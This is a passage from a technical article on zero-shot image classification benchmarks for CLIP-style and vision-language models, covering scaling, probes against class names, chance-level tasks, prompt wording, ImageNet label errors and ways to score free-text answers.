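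The best model also depended on the type of benchmark, with five different models leading across the seven types. NegCLIP, an 86-million-parameter model trained to tell true captions from similar false ones, led on relations with 70.4%. The model with the highest overall average, which is 50 times the size of NegCLIP, scored 50.5%. This suggests that a suitable training objective can improve performance on relations in ways that scale alone did not. However, the researchers who developed NegCLIP also created one of the relation tests, so part of its lead may come from training on a similar format.

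Al-Tahan and colleagues used only zero-shot scoring, which works poorly for tasks that involve judging distance or pose, so the flat curves may partly reflect the scoring method. The networks in Zhai and colleagues' study learned to count almost perfectly when given enough labelled examples.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) proposes a different explanation, that people leave things out of captions. Someone who posts a picture of a dog under a table will probably mention the dog but not its position. The paper tested 32 models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events. Neither more data nor larger models brought any of these abilities close to human performance. The models did relatively well at counting, the most common of the four in captions, as the explanation predicts. The paper concludes that reaching human level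 by scale alone would take an unmanageable amount of computing. That conclusion extends present trends far beyond the models tested and assumes that captions stay the same.

Even among reasoning tasks, the benefit of a larger model varies. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) studied models that connect an image encoder to a language model. In one set-up, adding 29 billion parameters to the language model raised accuracy by only 2% on a logic task with handwritten digits but brought clear improvements on two other reasoning tasks.

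More training data improves accuracy more on some object datasets than on others. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) reports results for a CLIP model trained on 30 million images and for MetaCLIP, which was trained on 2.5 billion. They scored 92.2% and 95.7% on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, but 19.3% and 82.9% on car models. The paper suggests that small datasets cover too few concepts and that machine-written captions often lack fine detail. The two models may differ in other ways, but CIFAR-10 alone would have given almost no sign of the large gap on car models.

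### Which weak spots have closed

More recent image encoders score far higher than CLIP did in 2021, but the gains are uneven. *Perception Encoder* (2025), a paper from Meta, introduced an encoder called PE and compared it with other leading models, including Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for two mid-sized models, whose image encoders have about 0.3 billion parameters each, and for the largest SigLIP 2 and PE models.

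| Dataset | SigLIP, mid-sized | SigLIP 2, mid-sized | SigLIP 2, largest | PE, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1% | 83.1% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Car models | 94.8% | 95.8% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Flowers | 89.4% | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft models | 53.2% | 67.0% | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Country of a photograph | 24.7% | 31.6% | 40.1% | 57.6% |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 67.9% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 75.8% |
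| Plant and animal species (iNaturalist) | not reported | 26.7% | 31.5% | 41.1% |

The largest models now exceed 90% accuracy on flowers, once a weakness of CLIP. Accuracy on aircraft models and countries has improved a great deal, but many errors remain. Species recognition is still hard, and PE misclassifies more than half of the iNaturalist images, which cover 2,101 classes in this test. PE also reached only 62.3% accuracy on household objects from around the world.

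Accuracy on aerial scenes has nearly stopped rising with model size. The mid-sized SigLIP 2 scored 75.5%, and EVA 18B, with more than 50 times as many parameters, scored 76.9%. Further training on images and on videos with detailed captions raised PE's accuracy on these scenes from 71.8% to 75.8%. This was the largest gain among the eight datasets that the paper groups as fine-grained, even though the additional training did not focus on aerial images.

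Over those eight datasets, PE averaged 83.7% and the largest SigLIP 2 averaged 81.0%. Most of the difference comes from identifying countries, where PE was 17.5 points ahead. PE was slightly behind on five of the other seven datasets. Without the country test, its average lead would shrink from 2.7 points to about 0.6. For a user who doesn't need to locate photographs, this average is little reason to prefer PE.

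ImageNet separates recent models even less. InternVL-C scored 83.2% on it and the mid-sized SigLIP 2 scored 83.1%, but SigLIP 2 was 13.7 points ahead at identifying aircraft and InternVL-C was 3.5 points ahead at identifying countries. The gap between two models also depends on which classes are tested. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions, and researchers usually test only the 113 of its 313 classes that also occur in ImageNet. PE led InternVL-C by 7.6 points on this subset and by 11.8 on the full set.

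These results leave out several tasks on which CLIP was weak. Of the 11 datasets on which zero-shot CLIP lost to the ResNet-50 probe, *Perception Encoder* gives zero-shot scores for only three: flowers, aircraft and RESISC45. It gives none for EuroSAT, lymph nodes, traffic signs, counting or the distance to a car. Zhao and colleagues report lymph node scores of 55% to 56% for some of their models, where guessing would score 50%. But those models scored only 21% to 26% on a newer ImageNet test set, so their lymph node results are weak evidence of what the strongest encoders can do.

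Other experiments in *Perception Encoder* suggest that such encoders may contain more spatial information than their zero-shot scores show. Small additional networks trained on features from PE's intermediate layers came close to DINOv2, a leading self-supervised model, on spatial tasks including depth estimation. Features from the final layers, which produce the vector used in zero-shot classification, did much worse on several tasks.

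One dataset may be too few even for a single kind of image. *Beyond Templates* (2026) includes scores for a MetaCLIP model on 12 collections of satellite and aerial images, which ranged from 34.8% to 87.2% and averaged 63.7%. RemoteCLIP, which specialises in such images but has an older type of image encoder, averaged 54.8%, yet it beat MetaCLIP on two of the 12, once by 14 points.

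## What the different kinds of test measure

A low zero-shot score on a dataset of textures, digits or satellite images may mean that the image features do not distinguish the classes, or only that they do not match the class names, which a few labelled images may be enough to fix. The score therefore does not measure only ability in the dataset's subject, as readers tend to assume.

### Seeing a difference and naming it

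Comparing the zero-shot score with that of a linear probe, which ignores the class names, helps to tell the two causes apart. If z is a model's zero-shot accuracy in per cent, and p is the accuracy of a probe on the same model's features, the zero-shot error is

100 − z = (100 − p) + (p − z)

If z is a model's zero-shot accuracy in percent and p is the accuracy of a probe trained on its features with labels, then p − z is the error that labels remove and 100 − p is the error that remains. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues measured 76.2% for zero-shot CLIP and 85.4% for a probe on its features, so labels removed 9.2 of the 23.8 points of zero-shot error and left 14.6.

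The split is approximate. A probe also learns the peculiarities of the dataset it is trained on, which makes the naming problem look larger than it is. The ImageNet probe gained 9.2 points on ImageNet but did slightly worse than zero-shot CLIP on average over seven distribution-shift datasets, so much of its gain was specific to ImageNet. A probe can also miss information in the features, because it can only add them up with fixed weights.

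People, too, can see differences between categories without knowing which name belongs to which. Radford and colleagues had five people sort 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. Given only the breed names, they averaged 54% accuracy. After seeing one sample photograph of each breed, they averaged 76%, and nearly all of the gain came from images they had been unsure about. Zero-shot CLIP scored 93.5% on the same task.

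Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained CLIP models with every combination of five image encoder sizes and six text encoder sizes on each of two caption datasets. For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy rose as the text encoder grew and then began to fall, while linear-probe accuracy kept rising or levelled off. The image features were therefore at least as good as before, but their match with the class names got worse. Char and colleagues traced the decline in zero-shot accuracy to overfitting in the text encoder and reversed it with a stronger penalty on that encoder's weights.

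The effect can be small. One mid-sized image encoder had an average zero-shot score of 38.4% when paired with a text encoder of 37 million parameters, and 37.6% with one of 145 million. The effect still limits how widely an earlier result applies. Gadre and colleagues found that zero-shot scores and linear probes rank models almost identically, but they varied the training data and kept the encoders fixed at each scale, so they could not have detected a problem caused by the text encoder's size.

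The table below applies the distinction to individual datasets, using two measurements by Radford and colleagues. The first is the estimated number of labelled images per class that a probe on CLIP's features needs to match zero-shot CLIP. The second is the lead of CLIP's probe over a probe on the strongest earlier network, an EfficientNet, when both train on all the labels. The guessing column assumes that all classes are equally common.

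| Dataset | Guessing | Labelled images per class to match the names | CLIP probe's lead over EfficientNet, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10% | 81 | −0.8 |
| STL-10 (objects) | 10% | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 1.0% | 3.5 | +1.3 |
| Pets | 2.7% | 48 | −0.5 |
| Cars | 0.5% | 6.0 | +15.9 |
| Aircraft | 1.0% | 2.0 | +3.2 |
| Flowers | 1.0% | 0.9 | +1.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 2.1% | 2.6 | +0.5 |
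| MNIST (digits) | 10% | 4.8 | +0.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10% | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| PatchCamelyon (tissue) | 50% | 14.7 | −1.2 |
| CLEVR Counts | 12.5% | 1.5 | −2.4 |
| KITTI Distance | 25% | 2.9 | +2.3 |

When a probe needs many labelled images to match zero-shot CLIP, it is usually because the class names work well, as on CIFAR-10 and Pets. On PatchCamelyon, the number is high because the task is hard to learn from a few examples. Zero-shot CLIP did badly there, but a probe trained on a dozen images per class did no better.

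### Everyday objects

CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Caltech-101 show common things such as ships, birds and trucks. CLIP scored above 90% on all three, both zero-shot and with a probe. On STL-10 it reached 99.3%, while human labellers scored 94% in a test that Radford and colleagues used to check their attention. A high score on such datasets shows that a model has learned the names of common objects. It does little to distinguish between two good models, since even a CLIP model trained on relatively little data does well on CIFAR-10. A low score would be more informative, because it would point to a basic fault in the training.

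The last few points of accuracy on CIFAR may reflect how well a model handles tiny pictures rather than how well it recognises objects. The EfficientNet's features were slightly better than CLIP's on both CIFAR datasets, and Radford and colleagues suspect this is partly because they did not vary the scale of the images enough when training CLIP.

ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, leaves more room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a standard CLIP model on 12.8 billion samples. It scored 79.0%, and their modified version scored 80.0%. Both scores are only a few points above the 76.2% of the best CLIP model from 2021.

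### Fine-grained categories

To do well on pets, cars, aircraft or flowers, a model has to notice small differences and also know specialised names. On flowers, CLIP's features distinguished the species, but the names were its weak point. Zero-shot CLIP did clearly worse than the ResNet-50 probe, and one labelled photograph per species helped more than the species names did. With all the labels, though, CLIP's features outperformed the EfficientNet's.

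Some of that weakness may come from the dataset. The released version appears to identify species only by number, so evaluators must supply the names before they can run a zero-shot test, and the score depends partly on the names they choose.

Aircraft follow a similar pattern: training on two labelled images per class was enough to match zero-shot accuracy from the class names, whereas pet breeds took 48. A high score on one of these datasets is good evidence that the model has learned the names and appearances in that subject, but weak evidence that it can make fine distinctions in general. Newer encoders do well on flowers, so CLIP's low score there did not reflect a limit of zero-shot classification.

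### Textures and satellite images

The texture dataset DTD has 47 classes with names such as "banded", "lined" and "striped". Zero-shot CLIP clearly trailed the ResNet-50 probe, but when all the labels were used for training, CLIP's features did slightly better than the EfficientNet's. A model can represent a pattern well and still lose points by matching it to a similar adjective. In UniBench, the 59-model comparison from 2024, Al-Tahan and colleagues found scores on DTD from 5% to 72%, with a mean of 53%. This wide range makes DTD useful for comparing models, although the score is not a pure measure of sensitivity to texture.

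EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, shows the largest gap between how well CLIP classifies from class names alone and how well a classifier trained on its image features does. Zero-shot CLIP fell further behind the ResNet-50 probe here than on any other dataset. But training on CLIP's features with one labelled image per class, ten in all, was enough to beat zero-shot CLIP, and with all the labels CLIP's features beat the EfficientNet's by 0.9 points. The zero-shot score alone could therefore lead a user who can label a few dozen satellite images to wrongly dismiss CLIP's image encoder.

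The low zero-shot score still matters to someone who has no labels. Radford and colleagues note that people without special training can classify satellite images reliably, so the score isn't low because the task is impossible.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST, one of the oldest and easiest datasets in machine learning, consists of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 in the test set. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, where guessing would score 10%. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, which is a linear probe without an image encoder, scored higher than CLIP.

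The comparison is uneven, because logistic regression learned from labelled MNIST images and CLIP had only the ten class names. About five labelled images of each digit were enough for a probe on CLIP's features to match the 88% CLIP scored without them. With the full training set, CLIP's probe scored slightly higher than the EfficientNet's, and even the ResNet-50 probe reached about 98%. CLIP's image encoder can evidently tell the digits apart, so most of CLIP's errors without labelled images seem to come from matching the images to the names.

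To find the reason, Radford and colleagues searched the pretraining data for near-copies of MNIST images and for images with similar content, and found almost none. Digitally rendered text, by contrast, was common, and CLIP reads it well enough to judge the sentiment of a printed sentence. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the old problem of networks failing on unfamiliar images. The approach depends on the training data being varied enough to make every test image familiar, which they call "a naive assumption".

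Three years later, Al-Tahan and colleagues found that the weakness was general. All 59 of their models scored below the 99% that a simple two-layer network reaches after training on MNIST. They then tested several explanations:

- **Similar digits.** A model might merely confuse digits that look alike. Al-Tahan and colleagues therefore accepted an answer if the correct digit was among the model's five best guesses. Models still barely reached 90%, where guessing would give 50%.
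- **Wording.** They tried three styles of prompt, each with the digits written as words and as numerals. Words beat numerals in every style, and detailed sentences about handwritten numbers worked best with words. No combination came close to the two-layer network.
- **Missing words.** They counted digits in the captions of LAION-400M, a public pretraining dataset. Each digit appeared as a word in at least 100,000 captions. For numerals the paper gives two ranges, 1.2 to 6 million and 15 to 48 million captions per digit, but both are large.
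- **A quirk of MNIST.** The models also did poorly on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, and on counting tests.

Al-Tahan and colleagues infer from the caption counts that a lack of training data is not the whole explanation. The counts are weak evidence, since a caption with a "3" in it may belong to a picture of three shirts or of a product with a model number, and Radford and colleagues had found that CLIP's data lacked images resembling MNIST. The SVHN result is a stronger argument. The models also struggled with house numbers, which appear in ordinary street photographs and should be much more common in the training data than white digits on a black background.

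Al-Tahan and colleagues describe the problem as poor number comprehension. MNIST results can't show that, because recognising the shape of a 7 requires no idea of quantity. The models' 54.8% average on the "character recognition" tests is also hard to interpret, because one of the four datasets is Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothes.

Evidence from newer models is limited. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports no MNIST score for its encoders, although they lead on many other datasets. Char and colleagues include MNIST among their 30 zero-shot tasks, but not in any of the groups they analyse separately. The results on digits therefore describe image-text models up to 2024 and may not hold for the best encoders of 2026.

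### Counting and distance

CLEVR consists of computer-generated scenes, and a model has to count the objects in a scene or estimate the distance to the nearest one. KITTI consists of photographs taken from a car, and the model has to estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle. Zero-shot CLIP did badly on both the CLEVR counting task and the KITTI distance task, but for partly different reasons.

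On KITTI, a probe on CLIP's features beat one on the EfficientNet's features by 2.3 points, and training on three labelled images per class was enough to match the zero-shot score. The class names add very little on KITTI, and captions seldom describe where things are. Among ten million captions, Zhao and colleagues found 219 that mentioned both a bear and a river, and only two of those also contained the word "inside" or "outside".

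Labels helped less on CLEVR. Radford and colleagues describe counting accuracy as still low even for probes trained with all the labels, on both CLIP's and the EfficientNet's features. However, the networks that Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned on VTAB learned to count almost perfectly, so frozen features may not represent the number of objects in a form that a linear probe can use.

Counting scores also depend on the kind of picture. UniBench's counting group combines CLEVR with CountBench, a test with ten possible answers. The 59 models averaged 31% on the two tests, where guessing would average 11%. The models barely beat guessing on CLEVR, so most of that gap must come from CountBench. A poor CLEVR score therefore does not show that a model cannot count at all.

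### Tasks at chance level

On some tasks, zero-shot scores are so close to chance that they reveal almost nothing about the models. Gadre and colleagues found five such tasks among DataComp's 38: counting and distance in CLEVR, distance in KITTI, and two sets of lymph node slides, PatchCamelyon and Camelyon17. All the models they evaluated scored close to chance on these, and the method of filtering the training data made no visible difference. They kept all five because leaving them out changed the average little.

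The chance level is only an average, and a guessing model can land somewhat above or below it. On a test with n images, about 95% of guessing models would score between

c − 1.96 √(c(1 − c)/n) and c + 1.96 √(c(1 − c)/n)

where c is the chance level. KITTI has 711 test images and four classes, so anything from about 22% to 28% is compatible with guessing if the classes are equally common. PatchCamelyon has 32,768 images and two classes, and the range shrinks to between 49.5% and 50.5%. A model that scores 52% on PatchCamelyon is almost certainly not guessing at random, but it is still useless for finding tumours.

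Few models guess at random. Many give one answer more often than the others, and a model that always gives the same answer scores the share of images with that label. If half of the images belonged to one of four classes, a model that always named that class would score 50% even if it couldn't judge distance. Differences between models near the chance level can therefore reflect which answer each model gives most often.

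UniBench's results show how many spatial tasks have this problem. The table compares the scores of its 59 models with the average score from guessing, calculated from the number of classes in each test.

| Ability, as UniBench groups the tests | Guessing | Mean of 59 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose of an object (2 tests) | 4.0% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Depth (2 tests, including KITTI) | 20.8% | 20.4% | 27.6% |
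| Spatial understanding (4 tests, including CLEVR distance) | 8.5% | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| Medical images (2 tests, including PatchCamelyon) | 35.0% | 43.3% | 68.6% |
| Satellite images (2 tests, including EuroSAT) | 6.1% | 55.2% | 75.7% |

On pose tasks, even the best of 59 models scores within a point of chance, so ranking the models by these scores would be close to ranking them by luck. On satellite images, by contrast, zero-shot scores can be disappointing but still far above chance.

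Char and colleagues left 11 VTAB tasks out of their zero-shot average because models "are known to perform no better than random guessing", citing DataComp. Only four of the 11 are among the five tasks DataComp identified: the two CLEVR tasks, KITTI and PatchCamelyon. The fifth, Camelyon17, is not part of VTAB. The other seven tasks that Char and colleagues left out are not in DataComp's panel, so Gadre and colleagues published no scores for them. They had decided against running some VTAB datasets that they considered ill-suited to zero-shot evaluation.

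UniBench provides better support for most of the exclusions. Its 59 models barely exceeded chance on six of the seven tasks. These six concern the position, orientation or viewing angle of an object, or distances in a computer-generated maze. Al-Tahan and colleagues do not list the seventh, grading eye disease from photographs of the retina, among the tests near chance.

Char and colleagues also dropped FER2013, a dataset of facial expressions, for the same reason, but this exclusion is harder to defend. DataComp does not include FER2013 either, and zero-shot CLIP beat the ResNet-50 probe on it by 2.8 points. A probe on CLIP's features needed an estimated 184 labelled faces per expression to match zero-shot CLIP, which used only the class names. This was the most for any dataset. Char and colleagues trained their models on at most 11 million image-text pairs, so these models may well have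 scored near chance on FER2013 even though OpenAI's model did not. Their models' scores would have been a better reason for the exclusion than a citation.

Rendered SST2 again shows that chance-level performance depends on the models as well as the task. UniBench's median model hardly beat guessing on it, but CLIP was well ahead of the ResNet-50 probe. A task that is uninformative for one set of models may separate another set well, or be informative under a different protocol. Char and colleagues kept all 12 excluded tasks for their linear probes.

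### Whether to test tumour detection without examples

Radford and colleagues doubted that a zero-shot score on PatchCamelyon is meaningful, because almost no untrained person could pass the test either. A person's failure would not suggest poor eyesight or low intelligence. They suggest that a test with a few labelled examples may be more meaningful, since it would show whether the model can learn the task.

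One reply is that the test shows where a model should not be used. Zero-shot classification always returns an answer, sometimes with a high probability, so users can't tell from the output that the model is unable to recognise a tumour in a microscope image. They can learn this from a published score of 52%, whatever the reason for the failure.

The reply is a good reason to run the test and publish the result, but it is still doubtful whether the result should count as part of a model's general visual ability. The warning applies only to classification using class names, and a classifier trained on labelled slides with the same features needs its own evaluation. Even a high score would not be conclusive, because slides from another hospital can look different enough to change it.

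## How prompts, labels and answer format change a score

The same model can score several points higher or lower on the same images in a zero-shot test, depending on how the evaluator words the prompts, which labels they count as correct and, if the model answers in words, how they convert its answers into classes. These choices sometimes determine which of two models scores higher.

### Class names and templates

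Radford and colleagues found that replacing bare class names with tailored templates, and averaging over several wordings, raised scores by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets, about as much as four times the computing power would have. On ImageNet, the template "a photo of a {label}" added 1.3 points over the bare name, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

Some class names are ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If the prompt contains only the name, the text encoder produces the same vector for both classes. Every image is equally similar to both, so the model can't distinguish them even if its image features separate birds from machines perfectly. "Boxer" is a dog breed in the pets dataset, but without context the text encoder may represent it as an athlete.

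Other class names are too vague or don't match the rest of the list. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) examined the quarter of ImageNet test images for which CLIP's first guess was wrong but the right class was among its top five. The class name "tusker" does not mention elephants, so CLIP can label its images "Asian elephant" instead. CLIP classified most images of the class "balloon" as airships, and using the more specific name "hot-air balloon" often fixed such errors.

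OpenAI wrote new names for ImageNet's classes, and most evaluators of image-text models now use them. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) measured how the new names affect the accuracy of Google's SigLIP 2. Without a prompt template, accuracy was 81.1% with the original names and 83.5% with OpenAI's.

### Random words in the prompt

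A prompt can also describe the class. One method uses the language model GPT-3 to list visual features and builds prompts such as "waffle, which has a round shape". It then averages the image's similarity to all the prompts for a class. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether the descriptions caused the gains by replacing them with random words and character strings, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m".

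Over eight datasets, a small CLIP model averaged 57.3% with a plain template and 58.6% with either GPT-3's descriptions or random text. On two other CLIP models, the descriptions beat random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Most of the gain seems to come from averaging over many variants of a prompt. A new method that adds descriptions should be compared with random text as well as with a single plain prompt, or its developers may credit the descriptions with an improvement that any text would have brought.

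Meaningful words can still help if they specify what kind of thing the classes are. Roth and colleagues added a broad concept to the template, such as "food" for dishes or "land use" for satellite images. This alone raised the small model's accuracy on EuroSAT from 40.8% to 48.9%. Low zero-shot scores on satellite images may therefore be partly due to prompts that don't make clear what the class names refer to.

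### Comparing models under shared templates

Shared default prompt templates, such as those in LAION's CLIP Benchmark, stop researchers from choosing wording that favours their own model, but a template can still suit some models better than others. Volkov and colleagues' ImageNet results for SigLIP 2 and a large OpenCLIP model illustrate this.

| Prompt | SigLIP 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| {label} | 83.4% | 83.0% |
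| itap of a {label} | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| a photo of the large {label} | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| a {label} in a video game | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Average of seven templates | 85.0% | 84.5% |

"Itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture". Whether SigLIP 2 or OpenCLIP leads depends on the template. Averaging gives each model a higher score than any single template in the table, so it is a reasonable default. The half-point lead after averaging is much smaller than the effect of the wording.

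Prompt wording can change how models rank across a whole panel of datasets. In *Hyper3-CLIP*, Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues (2026) compared their new model with two earlier ones on 16 datasets. With the prompt templates used in previous work, the new model came last, averaging 40.6% against 46.7% for the best model. Those templates are terse for dishes, birds and flowers, for example "flowers : {label}." Replacing them with "a photo of a {label}." on these three datasets, for all three models, raised the new model's average to 47.8% and put it first, while the best earlier model rose only to 47.4%.

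Almost all of the difference comes from the new model's near-total failure with the terse templates, where it averaged 3.3% on the three datasets. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that it had learned from longer phrases during training. The higher score is more useful for judging whether the model can recognise flowers, but the lower one matters to anyone who has to use existing prompts.

No single wording suits all models. In *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of people's postures in photographs, more descriptive prompts lowered MetaCLIP 2's accuracy from 68.8% to 55.1%, whereas the most detailed prompts helped SigLIP recognise walking and running. Using the test labels to choose the best prompt for each model is a form of tuning, though it may seem fairer. *Jolia* (2026), which tests models on three-dimensional CT scans, averages over eight prompt templates instead of picking the best.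 For some models, the best and worst templates differed by as much as 24 points in AUROC, the probability, in per cent, that a scan with an abnormality scores higher than one without it.

### Broad and specific names

A leopard is a feline, a mammal and an animal, so a model that recognises leopards should recognise felines too. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, tested this by adding 820 broader classes to ImageNet's 1,000. They scored each broad class in two ways. The direct method compares the image with a prompt for the broad class, such as "feline". The indirect method compares the image with a prompt for every specific class within it, such as "lion" and "leopard", and takes the highest similarity.

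The measure was mean average precision. For each class, all the images are ranked by their score for that class, and the result is higher when images of that class come first. A large CLIP model reached 33.6 out of 100 with the direct method and 72.3 with the indirect one. The indirect method was better for 775 of the 820 broad classes. The gap between the methods was wider for larger OpenCLIP models.

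Training on broad labels narrowed the gap between specific and broad classes. A model trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which includes many broad classes, had a gap of only 3 points, but it was much worse at specific classes. Xu and colleagues think captions cause the imbalance, because people who post a picture of a leopard usually write "leopard" rather than a broader term.

Despite these results, zero-shot classification can work with broad class names. CLIP does very well on CIFAR-10, whose classes include "bird" and "truck". Xu and colleagues ranked images by their similarity to one prompt, whereas ordinary classification compares different prompts for one image. Ranking is harder in one respect, because the scores must be comparable across images. Still, a low score on a dataset with abstract class names may improve if the evaluator lists specific examples of each class.

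### Wrong, overlapping and multiple labels

If a dataset's label is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked wrong, however well the prompt is worded. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, traced many of ImageNet's errors to the way its creators collected labels. The creators showed workers an image and a proposed class and asked only whether the object was present. The workers did not see alternative classes, so they could approve "mouse" for a picture of a desk with a keyboard, a monitor and a printer, each of which has its own class.

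Some classes overlap or have lost their intended meaning. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, as are "sunglasses" and "sunglass", although "sunglass" was supposed to mean a lens for starting fires. The class "tiger cat" contains striped domestic cats, South American wild cats and many tigers. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training images of this class, it labelled 57% as tabby cats, 24% as tigers and 7% as tiger cats. The other 93% of answers are wrong by the original labels, but many are reasonable and some are clearly right.

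Overlapping classes also affect panel datasets that reuse ImageNet's class list, such as Recht and colleagues' new test set. Relabelling individual images doesn't help if nobody can say how two classes differ. Several groups had corrected ImageNet's labels before Kisel and colleagues compared the results. Of the 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use as the test set, 57% were reviewed by more than one group. Kisel and colleagues found that the groups agreed on the labels for only 33% of all 50,000.

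The same Prague group then relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of these images show objects from more than one class. The original label is wrong for nearly 14% of the images, because 4% show none of ImageNet's thousand classes and another 9.5% show only classes other than the labelled one. These rates do not apply to all of ImageNet, because the group left out most wild animals, which are hard for untrained people to identify.

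The new labels raised the score of every image-text model. Models that answer in words gained 6 to 11 points, and models that match images to texts, such as SigLIP, gained 3 to 4. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.3 points, and one lost 0.1. Part of this pattern results from the new scoring rules, which accept any of several correct labels and count every answer as right for images that fit no class. A model benefits most from these rules when many of its answers had been marked wrong.

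GPT-4o correctly classified 38% of the images that have one correct label but were originally given a wrong one. EVA-02, the best classifier overall, got only 27% of them right. It had learned from ImageNet's training labels, which contain similar mistakes, so it could score well on the original labels by repeating those mistakes.

The order of the models changed somewhat. The largest SigLIP 2 overtook one of the trained classifiers, EfficientNetV2, but EVA-02 stayed first and the models that answer in words stayed at the bottom. The change was much bigger on a set of 159 images, from four classes of weasels and related animals, that an expert had labelled. The expert agreed with only 70% of the original labels.

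| Model | Original labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2, trained on ImageNet's labels | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 73.6% | 80.5% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 67.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 84.3% |

Each of these images has a single expert label, so more lenient scoring can't explain the reversal. With so few images, the scores are uncertain by several points, but SigLIP 2 went from more than 7 points behind EfficientNet-L2 to 11 points ahead. So wrong labels can reverse a ranking if only one of the models has learned the dataset's mistakes.

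Removing doubtful images is another way to deal with bad labels. Volkov and colleagues kept the 73% of validation images on which human reviewers had not disagreed, and SigLIP 2 dropped from first to third among five image-text models. But the top three were within 0.4 points of each other, and the images kept are probably easier than those removed, so the labels alone may not explain the change in order.

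### Scoring answers in words

GPT-4o and similar models connect an image encoder to a language model and produce text one token, or piece of a word, at a time. To use them for image classification, the evaluator has to decide how to get a class from the text, and three methods are common.

In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator lists anywhere from a few of the dataset's classes to all of them and asks the model to pick one. A shorter list makes the task easier, and so do wrong options that look nothing like the image. The 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues varied both on a sample of 625 images, scoring against ImageNet's original labels.

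| Options in the question | LLaVA-OneVision | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, with random wrong options | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Four, with similar names as wrong options | 88.6% | 92.7% | 93.1% | 95.9% |
| Four, with classes that EVA-02 often confuses | 79.9% | 83.7% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes | 42.6% | 63.7% | 64.2% | 74.7% |

All the models score almost perfectly when choosing from four random options, but GPT-4o is 32 points ahead of LLaVA-OneVision when they choose from the full list. The near-perfect scores are higher than the share of original labels that are correct. When an image's original label is wrong and the right class isn't among the options, the models nearly always choose that label, perhaps because it is the option closest to what the image shows.

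**Likelihood.** Instead of letting the model write an answer, the evaluator computes how probable the model considers each class name. If the name of class c consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, its score is

s(c) = Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁, image, question)

and the class with the highest score is the prediction. This guarantees an answer from the list, but the model has to evaluate every class name separately, which makes the test slow. Long names also tend to get lower scores, because each additional token adds another negative number. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this penalty, but it can favour long names whose later tokens are easy to guess.

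The choice between the sum and the average can change a score greatly. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) tested BLIP2 on classifying car models and got 48.8% with the sum and 1.2% with the average. The wording of the question also affects likelihoods. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) used 15 equivalent wordings of a question about whether content was unsafe. For the same input, the probability of "unsafe" typically had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings, depending on the model and dataset.

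In free-text evaluation, the model generates an answer without a list of classes, and the evaluator matches that answer to a class. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer correct only if it contained the exact class name. On a dataset of car models, GPT-4 scored 0.1% this way and 58.2% when given the list. The dataset's class names combine make, model and year, and few people or models would use exactly that form unprompted.

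Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder to find the class name closest in meaning to the answer. In the full-list test, they did the same for answers outside the list, which a strict evaluator marks as wrong. The next table gives accuracy on all 31,250 images with the original labels.

| Model | Free text | Full list, strict | Full list, other answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
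| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% |

LLaVA-OneVision beats InternVL3.5 when the models answer in free text, but loses to it by 21 points when they are given the full list of labels and scored strictly, partly because 27% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers in that setting are not on the list. The method used to match free-text answers to labels also has a large effect. Qwen3-VL's free-text score was 57.7% with one text encoder and 68.7% with a better one that also used prompt templates.

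The way an evaluator groups images into requests can also affect the score. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images per request to save money. When all ten came from the same class, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, because the model tended to give every image in a request the same label. A dataset stored in class order could therefore inflate scores without anyone noticing.

### Why models that answer in words trailed CLIP

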